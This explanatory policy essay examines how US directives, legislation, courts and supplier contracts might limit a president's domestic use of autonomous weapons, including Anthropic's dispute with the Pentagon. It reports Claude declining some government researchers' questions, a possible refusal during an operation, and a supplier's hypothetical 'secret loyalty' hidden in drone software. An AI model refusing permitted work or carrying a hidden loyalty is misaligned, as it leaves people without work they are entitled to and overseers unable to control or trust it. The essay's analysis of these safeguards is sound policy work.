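The treaty talks are unlikely to produce a rule on how a president may use drones at home, so any such limit has to come from a country's own laws, military rules and contracts. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but they restrict which weapons the armed forces may acquire much more tightly than they restrict who may order an attack.

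### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the fielding stage. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it stays within the area and period its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or request operator input.

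If the armed forces substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, its intended targets or the environment it is meant for, the officials have to review it again. On a plain reading, a weapon approved for hunting tanks abroad would need a new review before anyone adapted it for use against people in an American city.

The directive requires no senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal weapons used against equipment, or supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

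The directive does not say how many weapons one person may command or whose consent a president needs before using them at home. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so a force could avoid that review if one officer approved every attack and software did the rest. The president can also dismiss every official who takes part in the review. The directive binds only the defence department, so it would not apply if a president gave autonomous weapons to a federal police agency instead.

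Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

The directive also tells weapon developers to follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample was small,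 and some of the projects were at an early stage. But internal rules depend on having people to apply them, and the office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

#### The 2026 changes

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, which fell in early September, so the account above follows the 2023 text. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the order places accountability within that chain rather than with outside regulators. This is a sensible way to deal with a reckless colonel, but it does little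 to restrain a president, who is at the top of the chain.

The Pentagon also plans a single command for autonomous warfare. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered staff in September to prepare one by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a further memo two months later. The president could create the command on his own authority and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Confirmation would give senators a say in who commanded these forces, but not in the orders that person received.

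### What legislatures have done

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. This matters mainly because a president can rewrite a directive with a memorandum but cannot repeal a law without Congress. The draft would also require that people be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. It would forbid letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

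The records could help investigators work out afterwards whether a person or the software chose a victim. But the provisions reported so far concern how people control a weapon, and none would require a second person to agree to an attack. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment is typical. It would keep authority over lethal force with humans, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, but one human would be enough. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

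House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. If they drop the rules, the Senate committee may well try again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig, in its *Defense Readout* (2026), expects the committee's next chair to be Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the draft is largely based on.

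European rules leave similar gaps. In 2018, the European Parliament called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, but its resolution was not binding, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes military systems. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American one.

A 1968 passage in the German constitution comes closer to what is needed. It lets the government use the armed forces against organised armed insurgents at home, but only in a grave emergency that the police cannot handle, and the government must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. The rule applies whatever weapons the forces use, so it does not require a definition of "autonomous".

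### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Amodei defended the company's position in a public statement in late February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. Better engineering could fix the reliability problem but not the lack of safeguards, which is closer to his fear of too few "fingers on the button".

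After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military supply chain under two separate laws. The declaration went well beyond cancelling a contract, because it allowed the Pentagon to make other contractors stop using Claude in their work for it.

#### The terms rivals accepted

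OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Under the terms it published, the Pentagon may use its system for all lawful purposes, but the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so that later policy changes would not loosen it. It also planned to run its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard without asking for exceptions.

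OpenAI's exception is narrower than it sounds, because policy may strictly require a human to control each attack in only a few cases. The 2023 directive allows a weapon to choose its own targets once the senior officials have approved it. Keeping the models off the weapons may be the more effective limit, at least for drones that must work without a communications link.

#### Two courts, two laws

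Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's action "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system.

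On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law the court applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority held that this person need not intend harm, while the dissenting judge thought malicious intent was necessary.

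The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the decision relied on two incidents. Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

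The Pentagon now says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. The California ruling still stands, and the company has asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Neither decision depended on whether AI models are reliable enough to run autonomous weapons.

#### Who should decide

Part of the case for Anthropic applies to any manufacturer. A company should not sell its product for a use in which it believes the product will kill the wrong people, and it probably knows the product's faults better than the buyer does. Anthropic also stated its terms openly, so no commander would have discovered them during a battle, and the government could still buy from someone else.

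The argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a company that forbids some of what they allow is making defence policy without having been elected. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to remember which uses each one permitted. A model that has refused some requests may also refuse others unexpectedly, which would endanger troops who depended on it.

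These arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. If a company refuses in advance to supply a product for one purpose, the government can still decide whether to pursue that purpose, as long as there are other suppliers. But a company that can switch off weapons already in use could make military decisions itself, and the government has good reason to prevent that. NSPM-11 does so by requiring that no company be able to disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on. But it also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Observers largely see this as a response to Anthropic, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's article.

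A supplier's refusal does little to constrain leaders, though, while its rivals will take the contract. It would matter a great deal if only one company could make the weapons, but that company would then have more power over national defence than most voters would want.

### A disputed order

Forethought's researchers suggest safeguards that do not depend on companies choosing to act ethically. Several officials would have to approve certain uses of military AI, and perhaps a judge could veto those uses. The armed forces would buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, and the systems would refuse unlawful orders.

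Suppose a president has narrowly lost an election and disputes the result. A crowd surrounds the parliament. The president says armed groups in the crowd are about to storm the building, and orders the army to put 2,000 autonomous drones that can attack people over the capital within two hours. The opposition says the crowd is unarmed. Officials are divided over whether to believe the president.

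Such an order might not be plainly illegal. The US Insurrection Act, for example, lets the president use troops against a rebellion and largely leaves him to judge whether one is under way.

| Safeguard | Delay | Who could remove it | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent by several officials | Minutes, if they are on call | The president, unless a law protects the rule and the officials | Each official whose consent is essential |
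| Judicial veto | Probably hours | The legislature, or a president who ignores the court | Judges |
| Several suppliers | None on the day, but slower purchasing and repairs | Whoever awards the contracts | The government, at the expense of any one supplier |
| Refusal by the machine | Almost none | Whoever can change the software | Whoever writes its rules, and the machine itself in unclear cases |

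#### Consent by several officials

If three named officials must all agree, and each decides independently, the chance that the order goes through is:

p³, where p is the chance that any one of them agrees

If three officials must all approve a president's order to use autonomous weapons, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the order has a 51 per cent chance of approval. If the president has chosen all three for their loyalty and each is 99 per cent likely to agree, that chance rises to 97 per cent. Who appoints the officials therefore matters more than whether there are two of them or four. A defence minister, the speaker of the parliament and a senior judge would be a much better check than three generals whom the president could dismiss immediately.

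A rule requiring three officials to approve an order also has to work during a real attack. To use invented figures, if each official can be reached in time in 95 per cent of emergencies, all three will be available in only 86 per cent. Letting any three of five officials approve would raise that to 99.9 per cent, but a disputed order would then have a 94 per cent chance of approval if all five were reachable and each was 80 per cent likely to agree. A country can avoid some of this trade-off by exempting defences that only shoot down missiles and drones, as Directive 3000.09 already exempts them from senior review.

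In practice, officials influence one another's decisions. If they meet in one room with the president, each may go along because the others seem to, which is how the plotters Singh describes win over senior officers. The officials would do better to answer separately. The rule should also cover drones whose attacks a person must approve. Otherwise, the president could use those drones and have a loyal officer approve the attacks.

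#### A judge's veto

A judge could ask questions that the officials might be afraid to ask, such as what evidence there is that anyone in the crowd has a weapon, but two hours is very little time to get an answer. In urgent cases, American surveillance law lets the attorney general act first and seek a court's approval within seven days. The same rule for the drones would be too late for anyone they killed on the first night, though it might end a deployment meant to last for weeks.

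Judges may also be reluctant to use a veto. In the Anthropic case, the Washington court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved, and it had months to decide. A judge who had two hours to decide, while the president warned of an armed uprising, would probably defer even more. The veto would be stronger if silence counted as a refusal and the drones could not operate without a code from the court, because the president would then need the judge's active help. A president who could replace the judges, or have engineers remove the need for the code, could still bypass the veto.

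#### Several suppliers

If four companies had each supplied 500 of the drones, a company that had built a secret loyalty into its software would control at most a quarter of them. This protects against the company, though perhaps not completely, because a small force can be enough if the rest stay passive.

Dividing the drones among four suppliers makes it harder for a company to take power, but it hardly protects anyone from the president, who openly commands all four groups. It may even help him, because a government with several suppliers can more easily ignore one company's objections. If one company's drones would not fly, he would still have 1,500, and a company that set strict terms would expect to lose its contracts to the other three. NSPM-11 calls for multiple vendors partly because the administration does not want to depend on any one of them.

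#### Refusal by the machine

Drones that refused unlawful orders would replace some of the protection that soldiers' refusal provides, and the president couldn't sway them with threats or promotions. But the order in this case is disputed, and its legality depends on facts the drones can't check. If the president's staff report that the crowd is armed, a system designed to accept its commanders' reports will obey. A system designed to doubt those reports may also refuse when insurgents really are attacking the parliament, leaving a machine to decide whether the government survives.

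Someone also has to decide which orders the machine should treat as unlawful. If the supplier decides, it can veto government orders, which is what the Pentagon objected to in Claude. After the Washington ruling, a supplier that trains its systems to refuse orders risks exclusion even if it means well. If the president's own appointees decide, they can leave the orders he expects to give off the list of unlawful ones.

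The legislature could pass a narrower rule requiring drones able to attack people to stay inactive over the country's own cities unless officials outside the president's control have authorised their use. The drones would then have to check only their location and whether they had a valid authorisation, not decide who had won the election. Independent inspectors would have to confirm that the software still contained this restriction, and that the engineers who could remove it did not all answer to the president.
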